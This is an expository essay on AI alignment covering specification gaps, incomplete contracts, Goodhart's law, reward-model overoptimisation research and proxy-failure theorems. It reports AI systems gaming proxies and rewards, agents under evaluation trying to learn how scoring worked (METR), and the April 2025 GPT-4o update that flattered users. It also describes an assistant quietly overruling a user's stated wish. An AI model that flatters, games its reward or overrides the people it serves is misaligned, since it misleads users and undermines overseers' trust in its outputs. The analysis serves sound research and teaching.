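Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave an early warning about the gap between what people specify and what they want in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a grimmer example, a machine that learned from war games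 fights a real war and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The warning applies only to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before they finish. An owner who walked through his warehouse every week could manage with a crude instruction, because he would see the bottles pile up and change the instruction. How complete a specification has to be therefore depends on how soon someone can notice and correct its errors.

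### Contracts and the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing AI systems with writing contracts. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would state what each party must do and what each receives in every possible situation. Economists agree that people can rarely write one. The parties can't foresee everything, thinking through remote cases takes more effort than it is worth, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

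Such contracts work because nobody relies on the wording alone. Courts read implied terms into them, and both parties know roughly what their community would consider fair. A buyer who receives rotten peas can refuse to pay even if the contract doesn't mention rot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a machine that only maximises a written reward has no courts or shared norms to fill the gaps in it.

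Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. It learns the job in an empty room, but later a vase stands in its path. Suppose it earns one point per box and can move 60 boxes an hour if it drives through the vase, or 48 if it goes round, so it breaks the vase. The designer then adds a clause that deducts 20 points for a broken vase, and the robot goes round, because 48 points is more than the 40 it would now earn by breaking the vase.

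The next day the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. The new clause delays 12 boxes an hour. The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but it would fail in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's next case, where the vase is sacred and the patients themselves believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A general rule to disturb the room as little as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because moving boxes disturbs the room.

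A human worker would walk round the vase on the first day, although her contract, like the robot's specification, doesn't mention vases. She expects to have to pay, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. She can predict what the people around her would condemn, and she can ask when she isn't sure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine would need to make the same predictions and also give lower value to actions it expects people to condemn. A system that can predict people's disapproval of broken vases may still break them if nothing in its training made that prediction affect its actions.

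This argument generalises from long experience with contracts and doesn't prove that a complete specification is impossible. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. That seems too strong for closed tasks such as chess, where the rules define exactly what counts as winning. The claim is much more plausible for tasks like carrying boxes, where the work affects things outside the task.

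### Six things an instruction could stand for

Filling a gap in an instruction requires knowing what the instruction was for. The philosopher Iason Gabriel's 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* lists six things that an AI system could try to follow. Following any of them often leads to the same action, so showing how they differ takes a slightly contrived example. Suppose Daniel, who lives in London, tells an AI assistant to book him the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. His sister is getting married there at noon on Saturday.

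| Target | What it means | What the assistant books |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he literally asked for | The cheapest Friday departure, which lands on Saturday evening after a long layover |
| Intentions | What he meant | The cheapest Friday flight that arrives before the wedding, which leaves at 6 a.m. |
| Revealed preferences | What his past choices suggest | A dearer flight on Friday afternoon, because he always ends up paying to change early flights |
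| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and knew the facts | A flight on Thursday, because of a Friday strike that he hasn't heard about |
| Interests | What is best for him | A train on Wednesday, because he has an ear infection that flying could worsen, a risk he knows about and accepts |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to do, by his standards or society's | Two seats on Thursday, because he promised to travel with his frail father and would rather forget it |

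Booking exactly what Daniel typed clearly fails, and aiming at what he intended fixes the problem. But the targets further down the table require the assistant to know more about him, including his health and his promises, and to judge how much these matter. They also leave him with less say. He can compare a flight with what he typed and see the mistake. If the assistant books the train, he can object that he wanted to fly, but the assistant already knew that and put his health first.

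Gabriel favours values as the target, and looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. For a single trip, a good human travel agent would probably ring Daniel instead of choosing among the six, and ask whether he realised that the cheapest flight lands after the ceremony. Asking becomes impractical when a system makes thousands of decisions an hour, so Wiener's condition applies again.

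### The case against preferences as a full account of value

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, has settled on preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences can't fully represent what people value. The core of their case has five premises:

1. A preference ranks options without recording why.
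2. People usually construct their rankings from reasons, and these reasons involve thick concepts. A thick concept, such as honesty, health or cruelty, describes something and evaluates it at once. "Better" is a thin concept, because it evaluates without describing.
3. Different reasons can produce the same ranking and then point in different directions in a new case.
4. Some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale. A person may then neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good.
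5. Rationality doesn't require her to settle such a case.

The third premise is the important one for a specification. In the example of the nurse who stays late, the hospital's records are the same whatever her motive, but only someone who knows her motive can tell whether she would stay without overtime pay.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate incommensurability with someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. Philosophers have a test for whether she merely finds the two equally good. If she did, a small improvement to one, such as an extra $100 a year in the richer country, should make her prefer it. If she is still undecided, she didn't find them equally good. No single utility function can represent her position, because it gives each option a number,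 and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Some decision theorists reply that a rational person has to settle such cases, because someone could exploit her if she didn't. She might swap option A for B, having no preference between them, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. This works, but it makes her choice depend on offers that are no longer open, which some decision theorists think a rational person would ignore.

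Defenders of preferences reply more generally that a utility function can encode any consistent ranking. If someone ranks honest poverty above dishonest wealth, the function gives honest poverty the higher number. If she cares about keeping promises, it can score whole histories instead of single moments, with higher scores for those in which she keeps her word. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can do this. They say it is much harder for the simpler reward functions common in AI, which add up scores moment by moment and can easily fail to reflect that an action breaks an earlier promise.

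The reply is slightly too strong if taken literally. Someone might value any gain in honesty, however small, over any amount of money, and use money only to break ties. If honesty and money both vary continuously, no utility function can represent this ranking, even though it is consistent. Each level of honesty would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the different amounts of money, and the line doesn't have room for that many separate stretches. This limit hardly matters in practice because real choices involve a finite number of options.

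Incommensurable values are a bigger problem for the defender, since the reply assumes that the person can rank everything. The defender can use several utility functions at once and say that the person prefers an option only if all of them score it higher. For the would-be emigrant, one function could give more weight to freedom and another to security. If they rank her options differently, she has no preference. This keeps the mathematics of preference but gives up the single score that RLHF needs as its target.

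Those who defend utility functions as a way to represent a person's values still have no good answer about her reasons. They are mostly right that her values would fit into a utility function if someone already knew them in full, but the people who write a specification don't have that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour fits many different sets of wants, so no one can tell from her past choices alone which set is hers.

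### What 94 papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how researchers handle this difficulty in practice. They took four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it treats values as measurable.

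The annotators found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. They also found that 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while only 9% based values on principles.

The way Smart and colleagues chose the papers probably raises the 82% figure. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. A search that started from moral philosophy or law would have found different papers. Sorting by citations also favours older papers, and the collection stops in 2024.

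Smart and colleagues report that annotators agreed about 85% of the time on average, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70%. The higher number may describe agreement after the annotators had discussed some of their differences. On whether a paper defined value, they agreed 75% of the time and scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did better on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with 86% agreement and a score of 0.47. The finding that 79% of papers did not define value is therefore a rough estimate, though a large error would still leave a majority without a definition.

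A paper can have good reason not to define human values. One of the starting papers, which describes how OpenAI trained its language models to follow instructions, says that the method fits the models to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the people who labelled the data and the researchers, and not to human values in general. That claim is modest and accurate. Problems arise when others cite such methods as evidence that a system has learned human values. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's language models for its archives because the company claimed that its method aligns them with values, though nobody had independently evaluated that claim.

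### Roles and thick models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the standards of a social role. A system that gives legal help should meet the standards of a good legal adviser, and a general-purpose assistant should meet those of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who faces them, and refuses to harm others. They think developers already do some of this without describing it that way. People who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

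This is the most direct way to restore the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found missing. It works well for Daniel's flight, because any competent travel agent would mention the wedding. But many people worked out the standards for travel agents and nurses over decades of complaints, lawsuits and professional discipline. Nobody has comparable experience with a single assistant that gives medical advice, writes code and comforts the bereaved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't say definitively what its standards are and want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, but until that happens, whoever builds the assistant decides.

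*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for changing the format in which people record values. It objects to preferences, for much the same reasons as before, and also to plain text. Suppose a company instructs a system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are consistent with the word "helpful". If the company adds "but be safe" after some other accident, nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact.

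Their alternative is a "thick model of value", which restricts what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. For instance, a model might admit only criteria that are part of living well, or only those that people have used to justify their actions. Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which an AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and then what they would consider when choosing the words. The method excludes "pro-life" and "pro-choice" as slogans and keeps answers about kindness or support.

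Reasons recorded in this way should carry over to new cases better than rankings do, and people who disagree about abortion may discover that they agree about kindness. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and that few implementations exist. They also say that such models constrain only the form of values and leave the content to each person, but this claim is hard to accept. They give "Follow Biblical teachings" as an example of an ideological statement, and think a good method would find the value behind it. For some believers, following Biblical teachings is itself the value, and a profile that replaced it with "compassion" would misrepresent them. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who correct preferences for addiction or ignorance, because this requires outside judgements about what a good life is, but separating values from slogans requires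 the same sort of judgement.

### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company called it a "formal framework for model behavior". Edelman and colleagues had already listed it among their examples of values written as plain text. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

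The new version still contains rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command in which OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what someone wants.

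In effect, OpenAI has adopted Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's diagnosis. It has stopped trying to cover every case in writing and relies on the model to work out the implied terms. This is reasonable for language models because, unlike a box-carrying robot, they have learned from human text how people use words like "honest" and "harmful". But Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. OpenAI wants models to use their own judgement and also remain faithful to human oversight, and these aims will sometimes conflict.

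It is too early to say how well the approach works. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new text and is exploring new training methods. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, meaning several considerations lead to the same reply. Such examples don't show what a model should do when its values conflict.

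### Whether a richer specification closes the gap or hides it

A richer specification narrows the gap in ordinary cases. An assistant that understands what weddings are will not book a flight that lands after the ceremony. But adding detail isn't always an improvement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that paying for the parts of a job that are easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest, so a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores. Similarly, a specification that states most of what matters very precisely can draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. Later theorems on omitted features formalize this effect.

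The remaining errors are also harder to notice. A robot that smashes a vase has obviously gone wrong, but if Daniel's assistant books him a train and kindly explains the risk to his ears, it looks thoughtful, and he may go along with it without realising that it has overruled him. Reading the specification won't help him much, because "care" is compatible with both the train and the flight. Two companies could train models on the same five values and get different bookings, and each could defend its model by quoting the document.

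Lawyers and judges have long dealt with this problem. A duty to take "reasonable care" is as vague as anything in OpenAI's Model Spec, but people can usually find out what it requires because courts publish their decisions, follow earlier ones and hear appeals. The judge is also not a party to the dispute. OpenAI both writes the Model Spec and trains the model that interprets it, and a user who disagrees with the interpretation has nobody independent to appeal to.

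LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance. He thinks that because objectives will always be imperfect, institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and affected people need ways to contest those decisions. In *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book on the same theme, Nyrup (2026) accepts his account of badly specified objectives but thinks he applies it too broadly. A child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips has suffered a grave injustice, but she never delegated a task to anyone, and she would have no say even if every user could contest every decision.

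For the people who use a system, revealing the gap would take fairly little work. The people who wrote a specification could record what they think it requires in a few hundred hard cases, ask users to do the same, and compare both sets of answers with what the model does. If the model disagreed with the writers, training had not conveyed what they meant. Disagreement between the writers and the users would show that the writers had meant something other than what the users wanted. The values would have to conflict in these cases, because when they all support the same answer, a model can get it right while misunderstanding every one of them.

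## Goodhart's law and the ways a measure fails as a target

A specification or a score can describe what people want quite well until someone works hard to satisfy it. Economists and social scientists noticed this in government statistics in the 1970s, and people now usually call it Goodhart's law. The name covers several claims, some much stronger than others.

### What Goodhart, Campbell, Lucas and Strathern claimed

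The British economist Charles Goodhart made his remark, which he meant as a joke, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply because past figures suggested that it moved predictably with the rest of the economy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give his original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he grants that the oil shock and property crash of the time might have weakened such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the statistics that banks had chosen as targets.

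The regularity can collapse without anyone falsifying a figure. If a central bank limits the growth of certain deposits, savers may move their money into accounts that the statistic leaves out. The official figure then grows more slowly while spending and prices continue as before.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably described the problem before Goodhart did. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and it appeared as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In what is now called Campbell's law, he predicted that when people use a social indicator to make decisions, they will come under pressure to corrupt it, and it will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". If a police force promotes officers who solve a high share of recorded crimes, officers may corrupt the indicator by leaving difficult burglaries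 out of the records. They may also make the policing itself worse by spending their days on easy cases while a violent offender goes free.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that economists can't use relationships observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people act on what they expect the government to do. Such predictions can fail even if no one corrupts a measure or makes it a target. In past data, for example, unemployment may have been low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and the jobs don't appear.

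The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a slightly earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Taken literally, Strathern's wording predicts only that the measure becomes less informative. If every department learns to write perfect paperwork for its inspectors, the ratings no longer separate good departments from bad ones, but the teaching may be as good as before. Campbell's law predicts that the teaching will also get worse.

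### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They sort these failures into four types by cause.

The first, regressional Goodhart, comes from error in the measure. Suppose a bakery gives each job applicant a trial day. Her score depends on her skill and on luck, such as how the oven behaves, and the two are unrelated. If both follow a bell curve and everything is measured from the average, Gao and colleagues give a formula that amounts to this:

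expected skill = score × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(luck))

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely something varies between applicants. If skill and luck have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An applicant who scores 4 therefore has an expected skill of 2, and the rest is probably luck. If luck had a third of skill's variance, her expected skill would be 3.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four. The bakery will overestimate its new baker, yet it should still hire her, because an applicant who scored 3 has an expected skill of only 1.5. With errors of this kind, a higher score always means a higher expected value.

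Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases can fail in extreme ones, and optimisation pushes towards extreme cases. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the longer answers in a reward model's training data are always better, so the reward model learns to favour length. A language model trained against it then writes answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length improves them. The reward model was too simple in this case, but the relationship itself can also change. For instance, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

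Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it measures. For example, a teacher can add marks to everyone's scores without teaching them anything. In a subtler case, pupils' scores on two tests are correlated, and a teacher drills general exam technique. This may raise both scores, but it makes each a worse guide to the other. Causal Goodhart can happen even to someone who understands the situation perfectly. An engineer with an accurate model of the wind may build so many windmills that they slow the wind and make the model wrong.

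The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second person with different aims. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. Chinese students similarly put their phones in swinging cradles to add steps. In both cases the people in charge created the incentive to cheat. Sometimes the second person already has a goal and exploits the measure to reach it, like a spammer who studies which pages a search engine ranks highly.

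The mechanism matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. The bakery can discount high scores or add a second trial day, but counting the dead cobras more carefully wouldn't help the authorities, because the count was already accurate.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how optimisation can help at first and then do harm. An AI system gives a good answer to a question 49% of the time (true quality 0.9), a mediocre one 49% of the time (0.6), and a bad one 2% of the time (0.4). A reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one highest.

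Suppose the system now draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The averages work out as follows:

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four draws, the reward model mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. A hundred draws usually include the bad answer, and the reward model picks it, even though the score improves steadily as the number of draws grows.

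Gao and colleagues tested in 2022 whether real reward models behave like this. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

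They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the system's answers have moved from what it would originally have written. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 1,000 answers is about 6 units away and the best of 60,000 about 10. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score R followed two simple formulas:

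- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gains vanish at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

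Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model improved less when optimized against a proxy, but did not exploit the proxy more. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping the optimization earlier.

Regressional error alone would have kept the gold score rising, so something else must have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal error. Their experiment treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it left out errors in human judgement. People can prefer an answer that only looks good, and then even a perfect copy of their judgements would be misleading.

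### What later experiments confirm and revise

The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, though another AI model judged the responses.

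Collecting fresh judgements reduces the problem. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Retraining on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than the alternatives they tried. The gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. This fits the prediction Gao and colleagues derived from their formula, that repeated rounds would counter the decline but not remove regressional error. The experiment was small and again used a gold model in place of people.

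In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases under best-of-n and similar methods. Quality may rise and then fall, but it may also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. They call the result the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is misleading because the theorem allows steady improvement.

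*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and explained the shape of the early gains. Choosing the best of many answers resembles choosing the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. The highest of 10 draws averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. With n draws, the average maximum grows roughly with the square root of log n, and the KL divergence grows roughly with log n, so quality at first rises with the square root of the divergence.

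Aouad and colleagues also worked out how much preference data this takes. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The KL divergence that developers allow should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest case, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

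The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and agreed well with this rule, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxies. But a formula with log M instead of its square root fit those proxies almost exactly as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The rapidly diminishing returns are therefore much better established than the exact formula. Nobody has yet tested the rule on human preferences.

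Gao and colleagues saw no adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that AI agents being evaluated had tried to learn how the scoring worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

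On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

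OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

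Several tests could have caught the problem. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

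By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just begun to train on. If people press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training on those ratings produces more agreement, and a trial that counts them shows an improvement. The expert testers noticed the mismatch by other means, as the correction test requires, but this had no effect until after the release.

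Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight bias in people's judgements can grow. In the standard idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(b × score), where b is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time at b = 1 and 83% at b = 3. If the two answers scored the same, the figure would stay at 20%. A model that never agreed before training would not start to agree.

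This makes it plausible, but not certain, that the thumbs-up signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures that separate the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes. Some users may also have wanted the flattery. If so, the button recorded their preference correctly, but the company had failed to measure their longer-term interests.

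In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) blames cheating, hacking and flattery on training against narrow measures like user approval, and recommends simpler measures that are harder to game. But a thumbs-up is about as simple as a measure can be, so simplicity probably doesn't make a measure hard to game.

### Targets that improved what they measured

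Goodhart's law is a tendency, not a theorem. Goodhart didn't specify how soon a regularity would collapse or under what conditions, so if a measure still works, anyone can say it hasn't failed yet. Strathern's wording isn't limited to a tendency, and it is false if taken literally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a score that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks every option correctly, so selecting on it does no harm, however strong the selection. Mathematicians have worked out more general conditions under which a proxy does harm.

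An imperfect measure can still be a useful target under considerable optimization. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 units of KL divergence from its starting point before true performance began to fall. Picking the best of 60,000 answers produces the same divergence. In a system that answered questions by browsing the web, picking the answer with the highest reward model score out of just four made people like the results significantly more.

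Hospital waiting times are a case outside computing. In the 2000s, the English health service told hospitals to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) described how hospitals gamed the target. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. Yet *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated that the target shortened the waits of affected patients by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%.

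The mortality figure is more informative because the target didn't count deaths, and hospitals couldn't prevent them by leaving people in ambulances. However, the estimate depends on an assumption about how long patients would have waited without the target. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards to meet the target, which cost money, but Gruber, Hoe and Stoye think the shorter waits saved lives rather than the extra admissions. The two studies are compatible because a hospital could meet the target by cheating or by seeing patients sooner, and English hospitals apparently did both.

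## When maximising a proxy harms what it stands for

Goodhart's law gives no way to predict whether a particular target will help, as the four-hour limit did in English hospitals, or do harm. Several researchers have tried to state in theorems exactly when a target does harm. They study proxy failure, in which raising a proxy eventually lowers the value it stands for. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which describes the pattern in governments, biological evolution and AI.

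### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who wants a machine to improve the world but can't tell it everything that matters. The reasons are much the same as those Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave for incomplete contracts. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person cares about, and more of any feature is better. Each feature has a lower bound, and limited resources rule out having a lot of everything at once. The person gives the machine a proxy that omits at least one feature, and the machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

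Their example is a feed that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16, and none of the four can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

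Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

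The theorem also covers a proxy that merely correlates with the value, as Neth points out, because the proof does not require true value to rise with the features the proxy counts. However, the proof assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the others. This is true of many trade-offs in money or time, but a hospital that neglected its nurses' health would soon treat patients more slowly. When an omitted feature helps produce a counted one, a maximiser has a reason to preserve it, at least up to a point.

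Neth sets out how one might get from the theorem to a general argument against maximising proxies:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum.
2. It is bad if all the omitted features are at their minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The first premise follows from the theorem, but the second is sometimes false. In one of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Maximising the proxy drives x to its minimum, but so does maximising true value, because giving up a unit of x makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

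### Two features and a cost limit

Neth's main example also has two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources it uses, so the best state is balanced, with both features at about 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, and the proxy counts only x, so it is highest when y is 0 and x is about 4.25.

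The model leaves the machine's route open. Suppose it starts at (3, 3), raises x until it reaches the cost limit, and only then begins to give up y:

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of y adds only 0.08 units of x. Someone who starts at (3, 3) sees their value fall from 6 to 4.25. But starting at (2, 2) leads to the same corner, which raises the value slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

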